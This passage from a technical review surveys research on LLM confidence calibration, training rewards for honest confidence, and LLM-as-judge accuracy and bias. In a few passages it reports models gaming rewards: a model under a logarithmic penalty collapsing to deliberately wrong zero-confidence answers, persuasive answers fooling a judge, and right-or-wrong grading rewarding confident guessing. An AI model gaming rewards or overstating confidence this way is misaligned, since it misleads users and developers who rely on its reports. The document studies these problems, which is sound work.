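Thinking improved DeepSeek-V3.2's calibration on both tests. Its ECE on HLE fell by 0.246. Lower stated confidence accounts for 0.085 of that drop and, assuming the model was overconfident throughout, higher accuracy accounts for the rest. Reasoning models can still be very overconfident, as Qwen3-Next was. Gemini 3 Flash looked well calibrated on GPQA Diamond but was off by 51 points on HLE, so good calibration on one test doesn't guarantee good calibration on harder questions.

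The models almost never abstained, even when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10. At that penalty, a model with 77% confidence that answers has an expected score of 0.77 − 0.23 × 10, or about −1.5 points, compared with zero for abstaining. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer barely changed their behaviour.

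Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence fell below it. For penalties of 10 or more on HLE, this raised the score of the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2, divided by 1 + λ, from −0.610 to −0.033. Most of that gain came from abstaining, since a model that always abstains scores zero. Users are therefore safer setting the threshold in their own software than asking the model to hold back when it is unsure.

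## Training a model to report calibrated confidence

Training can reward a model for stating a confidence that matches its chance of being right. The usual RLVR reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to make the reward depend on stated confidence too, and have tested them on models with 30 billion parameters or fewer.

### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

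If a model has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly, a guess earns 0.25 points on average under RLVR, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The guess earns the same whether the model's stated confidence is 25% or 99%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded this way. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so this grading favours models that guess.

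The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from the factual test SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

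Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, answering is worthwhile only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right. With such instructions, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini.

The proof concerns incentives, which models may not respond to. When Wang and colleagues stated the penalties in their prompts, the models still almost never abstained. A new scoring rule would therefore probably have to influence training as well as the test instructions. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes disagreement over what counts as a hallucination, but the argument about grading applies to any wrong answer.

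OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave an early sign that post-training can harm calibration. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were right, but they matched less well afterwards. These results are for answer-token probabilities, which can be well calibrated in a base model even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

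Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, provide more direct evidence on stated confidence. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to write its confidence in a fixed format, then trained it on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 35.7% to 38.6%, but ECE rose from 0.419 to 0.609. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 78% to over 99%. A likely reason is that GRPO reinforces every token in a correct run, including the confidence figure, and correct runs already tended to contain higher figures.

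### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = y − (c − y)²

An answer with a chance p of being right earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and −c² otherwise. The expected reward is therefore

E(R) = p · [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) · c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

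The last term disappears when c = p, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right. For an answer with p = 0.6, the rewards are:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
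| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If the model's second choice has a 30% chance of being right, choosing it yields a reward of at most 0.09 on average, so the model never gains by preferring it to its first choice. A guess with a 25% chance of being right still yields 0.0625 on average if the model states 25% confidence, whereas an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, yields zero. The reward therefore encourages the model to guess and to state how likely the guess is to be right, and the user's software has to discard answers below a confidence threshold.

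Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that reports 60% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns −0.24 on average, but it can earn 0 by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it can again make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than an honest one. At p = 0.6, the expected reward for an honest answer is 0.6 + 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4, or −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. In an artificial task of predicting random draws, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. The model trained with the Brier penalty kept answering and reached an accuracy of 34.4% with an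 ECE of 0.02. On real questions, the logarithmic version did not collapse and was only slightly worse than the Brier version.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO. They trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with necessary passages removed so that the model would see questions it could not answer reliably. They trained another on 15,000 mathematics problems. After answering, the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and then a confidence figure. The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets. The first two columns are for training on HotpotQA and the last two for mathematics.

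| Method | HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar tests | Mathematics | Five unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 (39.7%) | 0.40 (53.3%) | 0.39 (56.1%) | 0.45 (47.8%) |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 (63.0%) | 0.46 (53.9%) | 0.26 (72.9%) | 0.49 (52.5%) |
| The same, plus a classifier | 0.07 (63.0%) | 0.24 (53.9%) | 0.10 (72.9%) | 0.33 (52.5%) |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 (62.1%) | 0.21 (56.2%) | 0.10 (72.7%) | 0.25 (50.9%) |

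On HotpotQA, the ECE of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward equaled its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. It would have got the same results by stating 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was lower than the base model's only because it answered more questions correctly.

That model is a weak baseline because it was never trained to state its confidence. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether an answer is right, is a fairer baseline. It came close to the new method on HotpotQA. On mathematics it had the same ECE as the new method and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. But it transferred less well, and it requires running two models.

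The loss of accuracy on familiar questions was small, at 0.9 percentage points on HotpotQA and 0.2 points in mathematics. Calibration on unfamiliar questions was much better than with the right-or-wrong reward, but still poor. On some of these tests, the model's confidence in several conflicting answers to the same question added up to more than 100%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the new model's output raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the average output length from 249 tokens to 113.

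The Brier penalty improves calibration more for some models than for others. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.38 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.09 with the Brier penalty, while Qwen3-8B's ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Accuracy fell by less than a point for both models.

One variant did lose accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained it on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning on mathematics. On unfamiliar tests, it had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.18, but its accuracy was only 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its trace and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

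### Confidence before and after thinking

A model that could estimate its chance of success before it starts might avoid writing a long trace for a question it has almost no chance of answering correctly. That estimate has to average over all the traces the model might write, while confidence in a finished answer concerns only the trace it wrote. Finlay and colleagues train a model to report both, with a separate target for each.

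For each question, the model writes 32 runs. If 20 are right, the target for confidence before thinking is 20/32, or 0.625, in every run. The target for confidence after thinking is 1 in the 20 correct runs and 0 in the other 12. If s is the share of correct runs, c₁ the first confidence and c₂ the second, the reward is

R = y + [1 − (c₁ − s)²] + [1 − (c₂ − y)²]

plus a point for correct formatting.

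Both targets favour the same confidence before thinking, c₁, because averaged over the group, (c₁ − y)² equals (c₁ − s)² + s(1 − s), and the second term does not depend on c₁. The group's share of correct answers, s, is the less noisy target. The choice matters more for the confidence after thinking, because the group's share gives a sound trace and a faulty one the same target.

In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked how many people each person with flu infected, given that one person had it at first and 196 had it after two rounds of infection. The model started at 80% confidence that it could find the answer. It set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, but the question asked for a whole number. It guessed 14, when the right answer was 13, and then lowered its confidence to 30%.

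Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter Cohere model on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They compared their method, CALIBER, with simplified versions of earlier methods in which the model reports its confidence only once. The table gives the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter model. For CALIBER, this is calculated from the confidence the model reports after thinking. The last row gives the result when the researchers swapped the two targets.

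| Training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.092 | 0.149 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| Best method with one confidence figure | 0.059 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.464 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| CALIBER, targets exchanged | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |

In the smaller model, CALIBER had the lowest ECE of the competing methods on all four tests. Its advantage was smaller in the larger model, where it clearly beat the best alternative only on GPQA (0.025 against 0.090). It was about level in mathematics (0.022 against 0.023) and on TriviaQA (0.111 against 0.119), and slightly worse on SimpleQA (0.399 against 0.374). The researchers chose which training checkpoint to report by its results on the mathematics test itself, so small differences on that test mean little.

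The gains were mostly in calibration. On GPQA and TriviaQA, other methods ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better at both model sizes.

The larger model's results do not support Finlay and colleagues' suggestion that CALIBER transfers well because the model first judges how hard the question is. On SimpleQA, this model got 5% of questions right, but its confidence before thinking averaged about 88% and was nearly the same for the questions it got right and wrong. Its confidence after thinking was much better calibrated, even though the first estimate was almost uninformative. The first estimate would also not have helped a user decide which questions were worth a long reasoning trace.

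CALIBER reduced accuracy in mathematics by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one, compared with the right-or-wrong reward. The training schedule may explain part of the drop. To stop the first confidence figure from settling on a few values, the researchers trained only that figure for the first 400 of 500 steps in the smaller model and the first 100 in the larger. During those steps, the models received no reward for right answers.

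### Using disagreement between runs as the target

Sampling many runs gives a useful measure of uncertainty, but doing so for every question takes a lot of compute. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) do the sampling during training and teach the model to predict the resulting uncertainty measure.

They first sample several answers to each question and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. From the similarities between the vectors they compute the von Neumann entropy,

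H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the normalised similarity matrix. If all the answers mean the same, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If half the answers have one meaning and half have an unrelated one, two eigenvalues are 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. This resembles semantic entropy but allows for partial similarity.

Entropy is not a probability, so the second step, Platt scaling, converts it into a chance of error:

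u = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A·H + B)))

The researchers fit A and B on questions with known answers. With A = 3 and B = −2, for example, an entropy of 0 becomes a 12% chance of error and an entropy of 0.69 becomes 52%. They then use GRPO to train the model to reason about an answer it has already given and state a chance of error close to u. The answer stays fixed, so this training cannot reduce accuracy.

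Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and also tested it on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

| Method | Factual questions, ECE | Factual questions, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | GSM8K, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to reason | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
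| Entropy-based reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Entropy-based training clearly improved calibration, while ranking was about the same as with the Brier reward. The Brier baseline rewards only confidence in a fixed answer, so it does not test Damani and colleagues' full method. The very low ECE on GSM8K comes from a single test and may partly reflect a coincidental match between the error probabilities learned from factual questions and the model's error rate in school mathematics.

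The target also shares the main weakness of agreement, because a model that repeats a mistake in every run is trained to state a low chance of error. Platt scaling can raise the estimated chance of error for all low-entropy questions, but it cannot identify the ones with a repeated mistake.

### Learning from right and wrong solutions

*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) does not use reinforcement learning. It builds on STaR, an older method in which a model generates solutions, trains on the correct ones and repeats the process. STaR discards wrong solutions, so the model never learns to recognise them. EpiCaR adds a second training task in which the model reads each solution, right or wrong, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. Confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so users need access to token probabilities.

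Yeom and colleagues trained six Llama-3 and Qwen3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on the MATH problem set for three rounds. The table gives ECE for four of them on MATH and GSM8K, which they did not use in training.

| Model | MATH, STaR | MATH, EpiCaR | GSM8K, STaR | GSM8K, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.284 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.338 | 0.223 |
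| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.541 | 0.671 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.215 | 0.364 |

Accuracy was higher with EpiCaR than with STaR for five of the six models on MATH and for all six on GSM8K. AUROC was also higher for every model on both tests, but EpiCaR's effect on calibration was much less consistent.

Llama-3-3B had the best Brier score in the table, 0.166, on GSM8K, where it solved 21.5% of the problems. Stating 21.5% confidence on every problem would have scored 0.169, so the model had learned little beyond its average success rate.

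Qwen3-8B was instead underconfident. It solved 89.5% of the problems, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.105 of its ECE of 0.364. The rest must be underconfidence, which means its average confidence was at most 74%. About half of its solutions to the harder MATH problems were wrong, and it may have reported similarly low confidence on the easier test. In CALIBER, training on problems that the models mostly solved left them overconfident on SimpleQA.

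In both cases, the model could still rank answers better than chance. Someone using the trained model in a new domain could therefore keep its ranking and refit its confidence scores, for example by Platt scaling, on questions from that domain with known answers.

### When no program can check the answer

All of these methods require checking which answers are right. The methods of Damani and colleagues, Finlay and colleagues, and Yeom and colleagues require this for every training question. Entropy-based training requires it only to fit the scale, so developers could in principle use mostly unlabelled questions. They would still have to assume that a given amount of disagreement means the same chance of error on labelled and unlabelled questions.

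Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because even small errors by the checking program could make training unstable.

A judge model can also grade the answers. The derivation of the Brier reward still holds, but p becomes the chance that the judge accepts the answer. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has a 65% chance of acceptance (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20), and the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 65%.

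A persuasive answer can cause a larger error. If it has a 50% chance of being right, and the judge would accept it 95% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, its chance of acceptance is 77.5%. The model would receive a higher reward for giving this answer with 77.5% confidence than for giving the answer that is more likely to be right.

For an essay or a piece of advice, there may be no single fact to check the model's confidence against. Yeom and colleagues say it is harder to define what a model does not know in legal reasoning and creative writing, and they did not test their method on either.

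## Whether reasoning makes a model a more accurate and less biased judge

Small models judge mathematics and code much more accurately when they write a reasoning trace before giving a verdict. The trace helps less with safety and factual recall, and it can lower accuracy when the prompt already contains the correct answer. Judges that reason also change their verdicts less often when the order of the answers is swapped, but they share many biases with judges that don't reason.

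### Three kinds of verdict

A judge can score one answer, compare two, or check whether an answer is correct. Scoring is the least constrained task because the judge has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. Comparing two answers doesn't require a scale, but their order can influence the verdict. When checking correctness, the judge may have a reference answer to match against or may have to work out the answer itself.

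A trace should help most when the judge can work out or verify the answer. Suppose a judge compares a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. If it solves the problem itself, which happens with probability s, it picks the right solution. Otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy is then

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

If reasoning raises s from 0.54 to 0.92, accuracy rises from 77% to 96%. Reasoning brings no comparable gain when the judge must decide which of two replies refuses a dangerous request more suitably, because the answer depends on the developer's policy, which the judge cannot derive by thinking longer. Reasoning also helps less when the judge has a reference answer, because there is little left to derive.

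### Switching reasoning on in the same judge

The cleanest test compares the same model with thinking switched on and off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs of answers from RewardBench, which labels one answer in each pair as better. Its categories are ordinary chat, hard chat with subtle differences, safety, and reasoning (mathematics and code). Each model saw every pair in both orders. The sampling settings differed slightly between the two modes, as Qwen's developers recommend.

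The researchers also tried other ways to improve the direct verdicts. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy in percent and its average computation relative to a plain direct verdict.

| Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Three direct verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
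| Seven example verdicts in the prompt | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Reference answer from a stronger model | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4 |
| Written rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

Letting the judge think before giving a verdict raised its accuracy by about 19 points on both hard chat and reasoning. Combining three verdicts given without thinking raised accuracy by less than 2 points in every category, so most of the judge's errors were not random slips that a vote could remove.

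The exception was safety, where rubrics raised accuracy by 11 points and thinking raised it by 3.5. The safety rubrics spelled out what a proper refusal contains, and penalised both hedged refusals and refusals of harmless requests. The gap was wider for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose accuracy on safety was 71.6% with a direct verdict, 71.7% with thinking and 84.5% with a rubric. A small judge evidently gains more from being given the safety policy than from thinking.

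With thinking, the smallest judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, improved from 51.5% to 70.3% on reasoning tasks but stayed below 50% on both hard chat and safety. A judge that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%, because each pair appears in both orders.

The computation figures include the work of reading the prompt, which both modes share, so they understate how much more text the judge writes when it reasons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted tokens instead in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens as a direct verdict, depending on the data.

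### Effects on consistency

Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes altered the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts. Most tests used a sample of 1,000 pairs. They swapped the order of the answers, or added a false statement that 90% of people preferred one of them. Other tests named the supposed author of an answer (such as ChatGPT or a human expert), mentioned a demographic group, or inserted an irrelevant sentence. In the verbosity test, another model padded the worse answer. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

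| Change | Direct verdict | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claimed majority opinion | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| Named author | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Demographic group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Padding of the worse answer | 73.9 | 83.5 |

A few results go slightly against the averages. On hard chat, naming the author changed more verdicts with thinking on (83.7% consistency) than with it off (85.7%).

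Greater consistency might mean only that the judge repeats its errors in both orders, but the accuracy figures largely rule this out. If a judge picks different answers in the two orders, it is right exactly once, so

accuracy = share right in both orders + ½ · share that flips

Solving for the first term gives a breakdown of each category. The breakdown is approximate because the two sets of figures come from different samples, and because random sampling, rather than the order, causes some flips.

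| Category | Right in both orders | Flips | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard chat, direct | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| Hard chat, thinking | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| Safety, direct | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Safety, thinking | 84% | 7% | 9% |
| Reasoning, direct | 65% | 24% | 11% |
| Reasoning, thinking | 94% | 4% | 2% |

On hard chat and reasoning, thinking removed more than half of the errors that the judge made in both answer orders. On safety, it mostly removed flips, where the verdict changed with the answer order, and it removed almost none of the errors made in both orders. This suggests that the judge may have lacked the right criteria for safety.

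### Where reasoning adds little

Zhang and colleagues repeated the paired comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs where one answer is objectively correct. The gains from reasoning were again largest in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge, reasoning helped only slightly and sometimes made the judgments worse. The gains were also smaller for larger models, because these already judge better without reasoning.

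From individual cases, the researchers describe two situations in which reasoning does not help. In the first, the better answer is obvious from surface features, so the judge chooses it with or without reasoning, and the trace only adds computation. In the second, reasoning leads the judge to consider irrelevant factors and abandon a sound verdict.

They propose using reasoning only where it helps. A small second model, called a router, takes a numerical summary of the question and both answers and decides whether the judge should reason. Its training maximises accuracy within a cost limit and gives extra weight to unfavourable examples in case later questions differ from the training data. On questions like those in training, the router matched or beat constant reasoning at about half the cost. On the three benchmarks, which were not part of its training, it still did better than turning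 reasoning on at random for the same share of questions. It beat the best existing router by about 1 point or less.

### Overthinking when the answer is given

The case against reasoning is strongest when the judge only has to check an answer against a reference. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave judges of up to 14 billion parameters a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution. Each judge answered "correct" or "incorrect", either within 10 tokens or after reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. To reason, the Qwen3 judges used their trained thinking mode, while instruction-tuned judges followed a prompt to reason step by step.

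The table gives accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, and on WinoGrande, which requires working out what a pronoun refers to.

| Judge | GSM-Plus, quick | GSM-Plus, reasoned | WinoGrande, quick | WinoGrande, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 96.0% | 85.5% | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 72.1% | 84.0% | 72.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.5% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 90.3% |
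| Qwen3-4B | 97.7% | 91.6% | 71.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.5% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2% | 91.6% | 93.2% | 94.7% |

Qwen2.5-3B, a model without reasoning training, lost the most in mathematics when it reasoned, dropping 10.5 points on GSM-Plus and 11.8 on the harder MATH problems. The three larger Qwen3 judges also lost 4 to 6 points on GSM-Plus when they reasoned, so reasoning training does not prevent the problem. Qwen3-4B's 23-point gain on WinoGrande seems to come from anomalously poor verdicts without reasoning, which were far less accurate than those of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter judges gained at most 1.5 points on WinoGrande.

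Of the 13 judges that could give both quick and reasoned verdicts, 8 did better with quick verdicts in mathematics, and 8 did better with reasoning in general tasks. Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the structure of the task.

Part of the loss in mathematics may arise because judges that reason assess more than the final answer. The quick prompt told judges to look only at that answer, but a judge that reasons may also examine the working and fail a correct answer reached by faulty steps, which the study would count as an error. These results do not conflict with the large gains on RewardBench, where the judge had no reference answer and had to find the mistake itself.

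Reasoning training had mixed effects on scoring. Phi-4-Reasoning is a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 with added reasoning training. On 80 conversations from MT-Bench, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with those of much larger models, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. On 1,600 summaries rated by people, Phi-4 did slightly better (0.52 against 0.48). One of the larger models, gpt-oss-120b, is also a reasoning model, so the MT-Bench result may partly reflect a similarity in how reasoning models score.

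### Judging by several criteria

An overall verdict can hide a trade-off, such as when one answer has sounder logic and the other is more concise. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of answers to questions with images, one criterion at a time. They asked 25 models to do the same and measured how often each model detected that different criteria favoured different answers.

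Xiong and colleagues tested three models that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B by GRPO on multimodal reasoning tasks. All three had improved at those tasks, but as judges of reasoning they identified fewer trade-offs than the original model and agreed with human verdicts less often where criteria conflicted. Xiong and colleagues point to the training reward, which reflected only overall accuracy. The results cover only one small base model and 109 prompts with conflicting criteria, but they suggest that training a model to solve problems can make it a less discriminating judge of how others solve them.

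The strongest judge in the study, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, judged 81% of individual criteria correctly on reasoning problems, but it got every criterion right on only 53% of prompts. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts raised the second figure to 58%. GPT-4o, which isn't trained to reason before answering, got every criterion right on 41% of prompts. On open-ended questions the two were almost level, at 33% for o4-mini and 31% for GPT-4o. These are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of either result.

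### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement with human labels can flatter a judge, because two raters who choose at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa subtracts this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose a judge and a person agree on 85% of items. If each answers "A" half the time and "B" half the time, pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.70. If each answers "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10% of the time, pₑ is 0.82 and κ is 0.17.

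Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, used kappa to compare 21 judges from nine providers. They collected about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026, all at temperature 0, on three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons with human preferences as labels, including ties.
- JudgeBench has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

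On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than κ for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 84.9% agreement and a κ of 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the explanation, cannot account for the whole gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a κ of 0.77 if the three labels were equally common. Their agreement figure leaves out every item that people called a tie, while κ apparently includes them. If so, a κ of 0.511 would correspond to agreement on about 67% of all items, and much of the gap probably comes from judges and people disagreeing about which items are ties. On RewardBench, which has no tied labels, the average gap was only about 10 points, and the correction for chance accounts for nearly all of it.

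### Preferences and correctness

The benchmark strongly affected how different the judges looked. The table shows seven of the 21. The last two columns give the share of answer pairs for which the verdict changed when the order was reversed.

| Judge | Reasoning setting | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | κ, RewardBench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | at most 128 tokens | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
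| Claude Opus 4.6 | not switched on | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 8.8% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | has none | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | not restricted | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Across all 21 judges, κ ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, but from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same κ on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457), while their κ on JudgeBench nearly doubled over the three generations, from 0.309 to 0.606.

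Noise in human preferences can cause this compression. Suppose people's tastes differ enough that the label matches the answer most people would prefer only 80% of the time. A judge that always identified that answer would match 80% of the labels. One that identified it 90% of the time would match 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so a 10-point difference in skill shrinks to 6. Correctness labels contain far less of this noise. A preference benchmark may therefore fail to show that one judge is much better than another at spotting errors.

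Norman and colleagues describe some judges as having "thinking" architectures, but their study does not test the effect of reasoning. They switched reasoning off wherever they could, did not use Claude's optional thinking, and limited two Gemini Pro models to 128 tokens of reasoning. Only gpt-oss-120b and possibly MiniMax M2.7 reasoned without such limits. Both did better on JudgeBench than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning off, but they also differ from it in many other ways.

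The results suggest that reasoning has little room to improve strong judges' scores on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 95.6% of the labels without its thinking mode, so reasoning could add at most about 4 points. That is far less than it added to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge on hard pairs. Measuring any benefit for the more capable models of late 2026 would require harder tests.

### Stable verdicts that depend on position

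Repeating a prompt with the answers in the same order cannot reveal position bias, because a judge can give nearly the same verdicts each time and still be influenced by the order. When Norman and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the same pairs of answers in the same order several times, its test–retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992, the highest of the 17 judges they tested for consistency. Yet swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs.

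The study's main measure of position bias is

|P(A wins) − 0.5|

where A is the answer in the first position and each pair appears in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0.5, and a judge with no preference for a position scores 0. The reported values run from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen3-8B.

These values are hard to interpret. Without ties, a judge that picks the same answer in both orders chooses each position once, so only flips can move P(A wins) away from 0.5, and the measure can't exceed half the flip rate. For Qwen3-8B that limit is about 0.095, half the reported value. Ties probably explain the excess, since every tied verdict lowers P(A wins) even if the judge has no preference for a position.

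The bias measure can also be low for a judge that often changes its verdict, because flips towards the first answer cancel flips towards the second. MiniMax M2.7 had a low bias of 0.020 but changed its verdict on 18% of MT-Bench pairs. The flip rate is therefore safer to use, though it does not show which position the judge favours.

Length seemed to matter little in this study, where the correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. This result covers ordinary pairs of answers under one prompt, and the researchers warn against generalising from it. When Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answer, about a quarter of the small judge's direct verdicts changed.

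### Biases of larger reasoning models

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models in related pairs. It compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 70B with a model built from it by distillation from R1. The models chose between two answers in four datasets of human preferences, and answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The researchers then added false claims that a majority or an expert supported the wrong answer.

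The table shows how many points accuracy fell on average with the majority claim on the preference sets and with the expert claim on the factual questions.

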